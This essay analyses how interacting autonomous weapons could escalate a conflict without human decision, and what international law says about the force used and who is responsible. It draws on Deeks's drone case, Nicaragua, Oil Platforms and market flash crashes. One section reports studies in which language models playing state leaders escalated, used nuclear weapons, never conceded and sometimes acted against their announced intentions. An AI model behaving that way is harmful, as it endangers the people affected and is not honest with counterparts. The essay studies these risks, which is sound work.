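# Escalation Caused by Interacting Military Algorithms: International Law, Responsibility and Proposed Rules

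## The bodies of law involved and a case to test them on

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades and are now developing versions that can attack more kinds of target in more kinds of situation. When rival states deploy such systems in the same waters or airspace, the systems can react to each other. This is an example of algorithmic interaction, in which automated systems respond to each other's outputs and produce a joint result that neither side planned. The result is an unintended escalation if it raises the level of violence or threat without a decision by a responsible human.

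International law has many rules on when and how states may fight. Most of them developed around human decisions, such as a government's decision to go to war or a commander's choice of target. It is not obvious how they apply to an exchange of fire that nobody chose.

### The underwater drones case

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has also served as a US government lawyer, devised a hypothetical that isolates the problem. Two states, A and B, separately develop and train fleets of armed autonomous underwater drones. Each state tests its drones in conditions it believes to be realistic and does not expect them to meet another state's unmanned craft, but the two fleets do meet.

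1. State A's drones detect unknown drones just outside A's territorial sea, the belt of water up to 12 nautical miles wide over which a coastal state is sovereign. They move slowly closer and use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and reads the echoes, to collect information about the other craft and their weapons.
2. The unknown drones belong to State B, which trained them to jam any adversary's active sonar. They jam it.
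3. State A trained its drones to treat jamming as hostile and to fire warning shots near the source. They fire.
4. State B built its drones to defend themselves against any object that shoots in their direction. They launch missiles at each of State A's drones and sink them.

Every drone in this case did what its makers had built it to do, whereas in Deeks's two companion cases a faulty system causes one disaster and an enemy's tampering with the training data causes the other. Each instruction was also reasonable on its own, since a navy could justify jamming an unknown vessel's sonar, or firing a warning shot before doing anything worse. An engineer with both sets of instructions could have predicted that the first sonar pulse would lead to the sinking, but nobody had both.

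Some details will matter later. The drones carry no crew, so nobody dies. State B's drones stay in international waters. State A fires first and suffers all the losses. The approach in step 1 is slow, but the remaining steps may be fast, and no human on either side decides to fight during them.

A crewed vessel was once in a similar position. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, a 2020 law journal note by Leys, describes the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, US warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Its officers had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. They had nuclear torpedoes and prior authority to use them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, judged that the Americans were not attacking and refused the consent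 that Soviet protocol required for a launch. The practice charges were a signal, much like State A's warning shots, and the crew nearly responded as if to an attack. In the drones case, nobody is in a position to judge such a signal and refuse consent to a response, as Arkhipov did.

### Four bodies of law

A note from the Hague think tank HCSS (2025) lists five branches of international law as relevant to military AI: the law on resorting to force, the law on conduct in war, human rights law, the law of state responsibility and international criminal law. Human rights law mainly protects people against states, so it has little relevance to a case where no one is harmed. The other four are all relevant to the drone case.

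*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may resort to force. Its main rules are in the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and force is also lawful if the Security Council authorises it or if the state on whose territory it takes place consents. Customary law adds that force in self-defence must be necessary, proportionate to the attack and close to it in time. The question here is whether either state's resort to force was lawful. State B would presumably call its missiles self-defence against the warning shots; State A would reply that warning shots are no attack. (Deeks's own tentative answer is that both states acted unreasonably in failing to foresee the clash.)

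International humanitarian law (IHL, or *jus in bello*) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Under the rule of distinction, they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, which include checking what they are about to hit. Lawfulness under IHL is therefore a narrower question, assessed separately for each attack. Proportionality has a different meaning in *jus ad bellum*, where it compares a state's defensive response with the attack that provoked it.

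The law of state responsibility governs the consequences of a breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out its rules in draft articles in 2001. The rules establish which conduct counts as the state's own, which circumstances excuse a breach, and what the state owes afterwards, such as reparation. Lawyers call them secondary rules because they do not themselves prohibit force or any other conduct. If State B's missile launch did breach the Charter, these rules determine whether State B is responsible to State A even though no official in State B ordered the launch.

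International criminal law concerns the guilt of individuals, such as a programmer, commander or minister. Its crimes include war crimes, which are serious violations of humanitarian law, and aggression, which covers leaders who plan or start a manifestly unlawful use of force. A state may owe compensation for a sinking even if no court could convict anyone for it, and a conviction does not release the state from what it owes.

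### Why the resort to force and the conduct of fighting are separate questions

Under international law, a state that starts a war unlawfully does not necessarily fight it unlawfully, and its victim must follow the same rules in the fighting. *How Is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to promote and develop humanitarian law, explains that the two bodies of law have profoundly different aims. States created *jus ad bellum*, the law on when they may use force, to keep the peace between them as far as possible. They created humanitarian law to protect the people whom war harms, whichever side began it and whatever its reasons. Whether humanitarian law applies therefore depends on the facts of the fighting, and a finding that it applies does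 not mean that the decision to fight was right or wrong.

The 1949 Geneva Conventions reflect the same concern. Their drafters deliberately wrote "armed conflict" instead of the older term "war". A state can always claim that its hostile act was a police action or legitimate self-defence, not war, and the ICRC notes that the newer term makes such arguments harder.

Because the two tests are separate, the same missile launch against the drones can pass one and fail the other. State B's missiles may have been an unlawful use of force and still have complied with humanitarian law, since armed naval drones are military objectives and no civilians were near. If State A had plainly attacked first and one of State B's missiles had struck a passing ferry, State B would have had the right to defend itself but might still have broken humanitarian law.

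The separation matters more than usual in an unplanned exchange, because the states could argue for years over who began it. State A would cite the missiles, State B would answer with the warning shots, State A with the jamming, and State B with the sonar. If the law protected civilians only after that argument was settled, the passengers on the ferry would have no protection in the meantime.

Scholars and diplomats have written more about the use of autonomous weapons during war than about the resort to force. Leys found only two papers that examined autonomous weapons and *jus ad bellum* in any depth, compared with a large literature on their use during war. He found the same gap in position papers that the United States, Russia and China submitted to the main intergovernmental expert group on these weapons. China warned in its paper that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start,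 but did not discuss whether starting one that way would be legal. More work on the resort to force has appeared since 2020, including Deeks's case, but there is still much less of it than work on humanitarian law.

### Autonomous weapons and systems that only advise

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, uses force whenever information from its sensors matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not choose the specific object the weapon will strike, and probably will not know in advance when or where it will strike. The weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. Landmines fit the description, as do the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles.

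A more elaborate example is the Israeli Harpy, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). An operator can launch it into an area without knowing where any enemy radar is. It circles, searches for radar emissions and compares what it detects with a stored library of hostile systems. If it finds a match, it dives on the radar, but breaks off if the radar stops emitting. People decided beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and fixed how close a match must be, while the machine selects which radar to hit.

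State B's drones divide the work in much the same way. Their makers chose the category, "anything that shoots in our direction", and the drones found something that fitted it. The earlier steps of the case are less clear. The ICRC does not treat a system as an autonomous weapon merely because it has autonomy in functions other than selecting targets and applying force to them. Automatic sonar therefore probably falls outside the definition, and automatic jamming may too. An unarmed survey drone and an unarmed jammer could carry out the first half of the case without either being an autonomous weapon, so regulating weapons alone might not prevent the second half.

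States and scholars still dispute the exact wording, but the common core is fairly stable. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes a US Defense Department definition nearly identical to the ICRC's. It also reports the wording that the intergovernmental expert group agreed in 2026 for *lethal* autonomous weapons, which covers systems that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair put on record on 4 September that the test is what a system is capable of doing, whatever its purpose or primary function. On that reading, State B's drones qualify if their missiles could sink a crewed ship, even though they sank only other drones.

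Decision-support systems are a separate category from autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes AI-enabled decision-support systems as computerised tools that give information to the people who make military decisions. Such a tool may flag an object in an image, forecast where enemy troops will move or recommend an action. The main difference is that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can strike at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person acts on it.

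How much that person adds depends on the circumstances. Suppose State A's drones had only reported the jamming and recommended warning shots to an officer ashore. An officer with ten seconds to decide would very likely have approved, whereas one with an hour might have asked what was out there. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "automation bias", a tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, which grows stronger under pressure. Someone who launches an attack based only on the output is in effect a rubber stamp. Blanchard and Bruun therefore warn that the two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart in practice.

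Even a hurried officer makes a legal difference, though, because a court can examine that officer's state of mind. State of mind can matter in all four bodies of law. In *jus ad bellum*, it matters when a state defends itself against an attack that it wrongly believed was under way. In humanitarian law, international judges have considered what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the particular object attacked, as Lieber Institute author Sari notes. The rules on state responsibility don't generally require intent, but the rule that the state broke may require it, and the excuse of *force majeure* can depend on whether an event was unforeseen. State of mind matters most in criminal law, where the statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge by default. When the drones fired, no human on either side had any belief about the object each drone faced.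 The closest substitutes are the beliefs of the people who had trained, tested and deployed the drones, and they had never imagined the encounter.

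## How interaction between automated systems can escalate a conflict

In the underwater drones case, nobody chose the outcome and no machine broke down. This combination distinguishes escalation by interaction from more familiar kinds of escalation.

Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, described escalation as a ladder whose rungs run from a minor disagreement up to all-out war. Richard Smoke thought that the size of an act mattered less than whether it crossed a limit that both sides had recognised and respected. A paper on automated weapons in The Forge, an Australian military website, relies mainly on Smoke's version, but this does not suit machines well. Each navy gave its drones its own private thresholds, so the two sides' thresholds did not amount to a shared limit. State A's designers considered a warning shot a mild step, while State B's designers treated it as the cue to fire missiles.

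### Other ways in which a confrontation gets worse

In deliberate escalation, a government raises the level of violence because it wants the effect. In inadvertent escalation, someone chooses the act but does not foresee how the other side will react. The Forge describes a plausible example from 2019, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an uncrewed American Global Hawk surveillance aircraft, apparently calculating that the loss of a machine would not provoke a strong response. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States instead launched cyber-attacks on Iranian radar sites and missile batteries.

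Escalation by interaction could be called a special kind of inadvertent escalation, since sending the drones out was also a deliberate act with an unforeseen result. But somebody in Iran decided to destroy a particular aircraft on a particular day, whereas State A's designers decided, perhaps years earlier, how their drones should respond to jamming in general.

In a malfunction, a system does something its makers did not want. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reconstructs the standard military examples, in which American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly performed badly, as it had in many training exercises. The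 battery needed human approval to fire, but the operator trusted the classification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew.

After that, the Patriots stayed on standby. On 2 April, one of them registered a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic-fire mode, and the battery fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

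An incident between these two dates looks more like interaction. The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it without killing anyone. The output of an automated system drew an armed response from its own side, although a person decided to fire.

The two friendly aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of the Patriots' 11 engagements in that campaign. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in a theatre with 60 batteries, so there were millions of opportunities for error, and even a very low failure rate was enough to produce accidents. A very low rate would also be enough to produce them between rival fleets that meet often, even if very few of their meetings could turn dangerous.

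An enemy can also provoke escalation on purpose, by hacking a system to take control of it or by spoofing, which feeds it false data. A third method, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking, exploits a system's predictable reactions and requires no intrusion. State B might have known that State A's drones fire at jammers, and jammed their sonar to get an excuse for the missiles. The record of the encounter would look the same as in Deeks's version, but State B would have escalated deliberately.

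Finally, people misread situations. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States called it an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate aggression. A machine's error can be mistaken for a deliberate attack in the same way. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) regards this as the obvious danger of autonomous weapons. He also describes a less obvious one, a miscalculation that arises when the two sides' weapons interact.

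One practical test is to ask what repair would have prevented the harm. Better identification equipment and training might have saved the Tornado, and the US Army later corrected the faults behind both shoot-downs. A navy can also protect its own drones against spoofing. But after the drones case, each navy could inspect its surviving drones, find no fault and deploy them again.

### Ladders of triggers

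A programmed response has a threshold (what triggers it) and an output (what the system then does). A ladder of triggers forms when each output crosses the other side's next threshold, as in the drones case, which escalated from sonar to missiles. The escalation stops as soon as an output doesn't cross the next threshold. If State A had programmed its drones to withdraw when jammed, the encounter would have ended at step 2 without damage.

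The steps can differ in size, because a designer can attach a large response to a small trigger. Going from a warning shot to sinking a whole group of drones is a much bigger jump than going from sonar to jamming. A ladder ends when a system has no further response to give or, as here, when one side has nothing left afloat.

The danger of an escalation ladder depends partly on what engineers call tight coupling, in which one event leads to the next with too little slack for anyone to intervene. Scharre takes the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable over a long enough period. If State A's drones had been required to report the jamming and wait an hour before firing, the same escalation would still have been possible, but an officer would have had time to interrupt it.

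Leys points out that rivals under pressure to field the newest systems keep replacing them, so the way two older systems interacted may be a poor guide to how their successors will. A navy also cannot solve the problem by making its weapons perfectly predictable, because an adaptable enemy could then exploit them.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop does not need thresholds. Suppose each side answers the other's last act with something proportional to it. Call the size of the answer, divided by the size of the act that provoked it, the response ratio. If State A's ratio is *a* and State B's is *b*, one full exchange multiplies the intensity by *a* × *b*. An act of initial size *x* therefore grows or shrinks over *n* exchanges to

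*x* × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ

The intensity grows if the product of the ratios is above 1, stays level at exactly 1 and dies away below 1.

Intensity can escalate quickly even when neither side looks very aggressive. If one side responds with 1.2 times the intensity it receives and the other with 1.1 times, each exchange multiplies the intensity by 1.32. After eight exchanges, the intensity is 9.2 times its starting level, and it passes ten times that level during the ninth. With ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, each exchange multiplies the intensity by 0.99, so it dies out slowly, taking about 69 exchanges to halve.

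Restraint by one side therefore helps only if there is enough of it. Against an opponent whose ratio is 1.2, a state must keep its own ratio below 0.83 (1 divided by 1.2) to bring the level down, and it probably does not know the opponent's ratio. Measurement errors can also cause escalation. Suppose both states program their drones never to give back more than they receive (strict tit for tat, a ratio of exactly 1), but each side's sensors overstate the other's acts by 10 per cent. The product of the effective ratios is then 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21, and the intensity reaches ten times its starting level in about twelve exchanges.

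This model is crude. Real response ratios would not stay constant, ammunition runs out, and there is no natural unit for comparing a sonar pulse with a missile. The model works better for measurable quantities, such as the number of drones in an area, the power of a jamming signal or the rate of fire. The two mechanisms can also combine. For example, a feedback loop might send more and more drones into a strait until two come close enough to set off a ladder.

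### A $23.7 million textbook and the 2010 flash crash

In some commercial cases, both sides' programs were real. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. The biologist Michael Eisen, quoted in The Register (2011), worked out their pricing rules from the prices. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Multiplying the two factors gives about 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a day.

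Each rule had an ordinary purpose. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains that profnath's rule kept its price just below its competitor's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and charged more so that it could buy a copy elsewhere if somebody ordered one. According to a passage reproduced in Heer's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the cheaper new copy already cost $1,730,045.91 when a member of Eisen's laboratory looked for one. Used copies started at $35.54. At 27 per cent a day, the price would take about eleven days to rise from $1.73 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) dates the peak to 18 April, when profnath noticed.

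In this loop, one party undercut the other every day, but the price still soared because a ratio of 0.9983 is far too high to offset one of 1.27. The loop was also slow enough that either seller could have checked the price on any morning and stopped it.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster, and its causes are less clear. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the start to an automated program that completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than people can react, then interacted with it and drove prices down. Human investors added to the fall by selling too.

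The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* treats high-frequency trading programs as the main cause of the crash. Scharre is more cautious, because later work has disputed the official account. The US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market in 2015, and independent researchers point to several causes acting at once. On all of these accounts, automated trading at least made the crash worse. The crash is therefore good evidence that interacting programs can amplify a shock, but weaker evidence that they can start one.

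After the crash of 1987, stock exchanges adopted a rule that halted all trading if a whole index moved too fast. The flash crash exposed the limits of that rule, and regulators added halts for individual shares. By 2016, a handful of these halts occurred on an average day, though more than 1,000 had occurred on a single day in August 2015. Sudden falls evidently still begin, but the halts interrupt them. Proposals to build similar circuit breakers into weapons face a difficulty because an exchange has authority over all its traders, whereas no one has such authority over two rival navies.

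### Drone incidents and simulated crises

The Forge describes a chain of reactions that began on 10 February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace and Israeli air defences shot it down. Israel's leaders decided that this would not deter further flights and bombed the airbase the drone had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid. Israel then struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened. Each step prompted the next, but people decided on them. The same is true of the Global Hawk incident and the 2023 collision between a Russian fighter and an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea.

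There is some evidence that people react more mildly when only machines are lost. In wargames and surveys that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran, participants retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. If real governments behave the same way, a clash like the one between State A and State B might escalate no further once it reached human decision-makers. The Forge warns that leaders who expect a mild reaction may take more risks with drones, and against them.

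Newer experiments put language models, the technology behind chatbots, in charge of simulated states. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with five models from 2023 or earlier. In each simulation, eight nations controlled by the same model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, on each of 14 simulated days. All five models showed some form of escalation, at times that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

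It is unclear how much of this escalation came from the models and how much from their instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each condition ten times. Under the original instructions, nations had an average escalation score of 6.37. Adding fewer than 50 words that instructed the model to think through de-escalation strategies before acting lowered the average by 57 per cent, to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of the model's output lowered it by up to 48 per cent. The tendency to escalate therefore does not appear to be a fixed trait of the technology, although some escalation remained in every condition. The experiment did not measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their other goals.

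In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested stronger models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After one player took a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

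The game also included accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher. The opponent saw the action but did not know that it was accidental. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, which were lower rungs but already extreme.

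The scoring is a reason for caution about these results. On each turn, the player who took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a player with enough territory won the game. A model that inferred this rule had a purer incentive to escalate than most real leaders would have. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

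*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without an opponent, using multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and nuclear threats between 8 and 22 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 also took part in Payne's tournament, where it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games.

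Part of that gap arises because each game offers many chances to use a weapon. If a player had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length. The rest of the gap could come from the presence of an opponent, the scoring, the deadlines in some games or the accidents, but the two designs differ too much to tell which.

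Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A navy trying to predict how a rival's model would respond might therefore find no stable threshold or ratio to use in its planning.

None of these four studies involves interacting weapons. In three of them, models react to each other, but they choose a state's policy one turn at a time. The models in the benchmark don't react to any other actor. The booksellers and the stock market are better evidence that automated systems in actual use can drive each other to a result that neither owner wanted. Extending this to weapons is an inference from the two mechanisms. It seems reasonable, but nobody knows how often such escalation would happen in practice.

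### How much depends on machine speed

One objection to the idea of a "flash war", a conflict that is over before anyone can intervene, is that faster computers do not make missiles fly faster. In many conflicts, the pace depends on how quickly weapons and troops move and how long governments take to decide. A state that detects long-range missiles gains little by responding in one second instead of several minutes, and it has good reason to wait, because other sensors may show that the alarm is false.

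A Soviet false alarm in 1983 supports the objection. On 26 September, a warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. Satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Petrov had time to doubt the alarm, even though the Soviet Union would have had only minutes to decide on a response.

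Machine speed matters most where a strike takes less time than a human decision, as with cyber operations, electronic jamming, directed-energy weapons and drones at short range. Leys gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles. Crews can set it to fire automatically because they could lose the ship while waiting for approval. The drones case fits this description only from the jamming onwards. During the slow approach before that, an officer would have had time to intervene if any had been in contact with the drones.

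Slow interactions can still escalate if nobody is monitoring them, as happened with the booksellers, who had a whole day between steps. The same could happen with underwater drones on a long patrol without communications. Each side could send more craft, or move them closer, in response to the other before anyone ashore looked at the pattern.

A fast exchange between automated systems can also lead to a slower escalation between governments. For example, two automated cyber systems might fight for a few seconds and damage a network that carries warnings of nuclear attack. The state that lost part of its warning system could interpret the damage as preparation for a first strike. People would then have time to decide, but they might struggle to find out what had happened. Asking the other side might not settle the question. As Scharre notes, Soviet officers in 1983 could have used the hotline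 to ask whether the United States had launched missiles, but the American government would have said no even if it had.

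## Whether an unintended act is a use of force or an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the "use of force", and Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence against an "armed attack", which is a different threshold. The Charter defines neither term, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, treats an armed attack as one of the gravest forms of force. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force without having the right to respond with force.

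In the underwater drones case, State B can justify its missile launch under Article 51 only if State A's warning shots were an armed attack, or at least the start of one. State A can lawfully answer the sinking with force only if the sinking was an armed attack. If either threshold requires an intention to attack, it is unclear whose intention would count.

### Gravity in the Nicaragua judgment

The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters, attacked ports and oil installations, and supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua.

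The Court found that the minelaying and the attacks on ports were uses of force. Arming and training the contras also involved the threat or use of force, but giving them money did not. The Court set a higher threshold for an armed attack. Regular troops crossing a border can commit one, and so can armed bands that a state sends, if the "scale and effects" of the operation go beyond a "mere frontier incident". Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack. Nicaragua's alleged supply of arms to the opposition in El Salvador therefore did not give any state a right of self-defence, even at its peak.

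The Court apparently thought motive had some bearing on whether an act is an armed attack, even though scale and effects are outward facts, which suggests that intent is irrelevant. It remarked that it knew very little about the circumstances or "possible motivations" of some raids from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica, which made it difficult to decide whether they were armed attacks. The remark is brief, though, and the Court had other grounds for rejecting the American argument, including that neither Honduras nor Costa Rica had asked for help against an armed attack.

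The United States has long rejected the view that an armed attack has a higher threshold than a use of force. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force.

### Mines and missiles in the Persian Gulf

The Court came closer to addressing intent in the *Oil Platforms* case. During the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, both sides laid mines in the Gulf. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The US Navy attacked an Iranian oil complex three days later. In April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine, which injured ten sailors, and the navy attacked two more complexes.

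In 2003 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had not acted in lawful self-defence. A state that claims self-defence must prove the facts of the armed attack, and the United States could not prove that Iran had fired the missile or laid the mine. Drones could make such facts harder to prove. Leys points out that an expendable weapon like the Harpy, which dives onto its target, may destroy the only record of why it struck.

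The Court then assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was responsible for the incidents before the first American attack, and still found no armed attack. It reasoned that the missile, fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular and had been programmed only to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. It also found no evidence that Iran's alleged minelaying was "aimed specifically at the United States", and no proof that the mine hit by another American-flagged ship, the *Bridgeton*, was laid with the "specific intention" of harming that ship or other American vessels.

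Taken literally, this reasoning would exclude many attacks by autonomous weapons. A navy that releases a weapon to search for its own target does not aim at a particular ship, and State B's designers had no particular state in mind. However, the Gulf was full of ships from many countries during a war between two others, so the Court may only have been asking which state, if any, was the victim. On that reading, the drones case is easier because State B's missiles homed in only on State A's craft.

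The Court's treatment of the *Samuel B. Roberts* gives some support to this narrower reading. The Court did not exclude the possibility that mining a single military vessel could be enough to justify self-defence, and it did not repeat the demand for a specific intention. This matters because a mine explodes whichever ship touches it. Still, the United States had alleged that Iran meant to hit American ships, so the Court did not need to address a case without that intention.

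### Whether Article 2(4) requires intent

Most writers on the subject think that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it uses force intentionally. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) distinguishes three versions of this view, which lead to different conclusions in the drones case.

- **Specific intent** means that the state intended to hit a particular target and did hit it. State B did not choose State A's drones as a target, so it lacked this intent.
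- **Hostile intent** means that the state intended to use force against a particular other state, even if it then hit the wrong thing there. State B lacked this too.
- **General intent** means that the state launched an operation intending to use force, wherever the effects were felt. A missile that launches itself because of a technical fault does not qualify.

State B arguably had general intent, because its navy sent out armed drones with a standing instruction to launch missiles at anything that shot in their direction. The instruction expressed a conditional intention to use force, and State A's drones met the condition. This kind of interaction is therefore easier to treat as intentional than a malfunction, even though neither government wanted the result.

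Writers who have examined the question closely, such as Olivier Corten and Christian Henderson, mostly favour requiring hostile intent. They argue that Article 2(4) grew out of the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy", and that war in this sense implies a purpose. Buchan replies that the Charter's drafters chose the broader word "force". A second argument is that force is a severe kind of unlawful intervention, which requires coercion, and it is odd to speak of coercing somebody by accident. But force can be violent without being coercive, and State B's missiles were not an attempt to make State A do anything. The same writers also note that Article 2(4) covers threats, which require intent. This seems a weak reason to require intent for force, because an explosion, unlike a threat, need not convey a message.

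For writers who think a use of force requires hostile intent, the main example from state practice is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. American pilots hit it by mistake during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia because their map was out of date. China called the bombing a violation of its sovereignty but did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching the prohibition on force. These writers say this was because the United States had no hostile intent towards China. In the Security Council, however, China's representative said that the bombing broke international law "whether deliberate or not", and the Russian and Iraqi representatives said that it violated the Charter. Buchan infers that they had Article 2(4) in mind. That is plausible, but none of them cited the article, so the incident is weak evidence for either side.

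The contrary view is that an act's effects are enough, even without intent. Buchan defends this view, citing Tom Ruys, who found no express authority for requiring intent, and Ian Brownlie, who wrote in 1963 that a state's aggressive intention was "something of a chimera". Buchan's best evidence comes from more recent statements by many governments on how the law applies to cyber operations, which can easily spread beyond their targets. He finds no statement that makes intent or negligence a condition of a breach. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the United States has listed intent as one factor among several.

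Under a middle position, negligence is enough. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran argued that even if the crew had misidentified the plane, the mistake was so grossly negligent that the act was still unlawful. Nigeria defended its occupation of the disputed Bakassi Peninsula partly by claiming a "reasonable mistake" about who owned it, but the Court decided the case without ruling on whether such a mistake is a defence to a breach of Article 2(4).

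The effects view still requires that the state caused the harm, so a state is not liable for everything that follows from its conduct. Buchan treats "reasonably expected" as part of this causal test, not as a test of fault. The two tests are hard to separate, since a state that ignores harm it should have expected will often look negligent too. In the drones case, State A's sonar pulse started the chain of events, but three more machine responses came between the pulse and the sinking. State B's missiles caused the sinking directly.

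The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), written by an international group of legal experts, addresses the higher threshold of an armed attack. The experts considered a spying operation that unexpectedly does serious damage to another state's computer systems. Most of them thought that whether this was an armed attack depended only on its scale and effects, not on intention, while others would not call it one. The majority added that the victim might struggle to show that it needed to respond with force. State A would face the same difficulty, because its drones are already lost and its rival may not want to sink any more.

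### Leys's argument about weapons and fighters

Leys arrives at the problem by a different route, which does not depend on a general requirement of intent. He argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon may open no right of self-defence at all:

1. A state has a right of self-defence only if an armed attack occurs.
2. Under the Nicaragua judgment, sending fighters against another state can be an armed attack, but supplying weapons cannot.
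3. Autonomous weapons are weapons.
4. If such a weapon strikes without a commander's order, the state that owns it has therefore sent a weapon and not a fighter, and the victim may have suffered no armed attack.

He makes an exception for direct orders. If a soldier orders an autonomous weapon to shoot down another state's aircraft, it would be absurd to deny that this is an armed attack merely because the machine does the targeting and firing. He also presents the conclusion as legally unsettled and expects readers to be sceptical.

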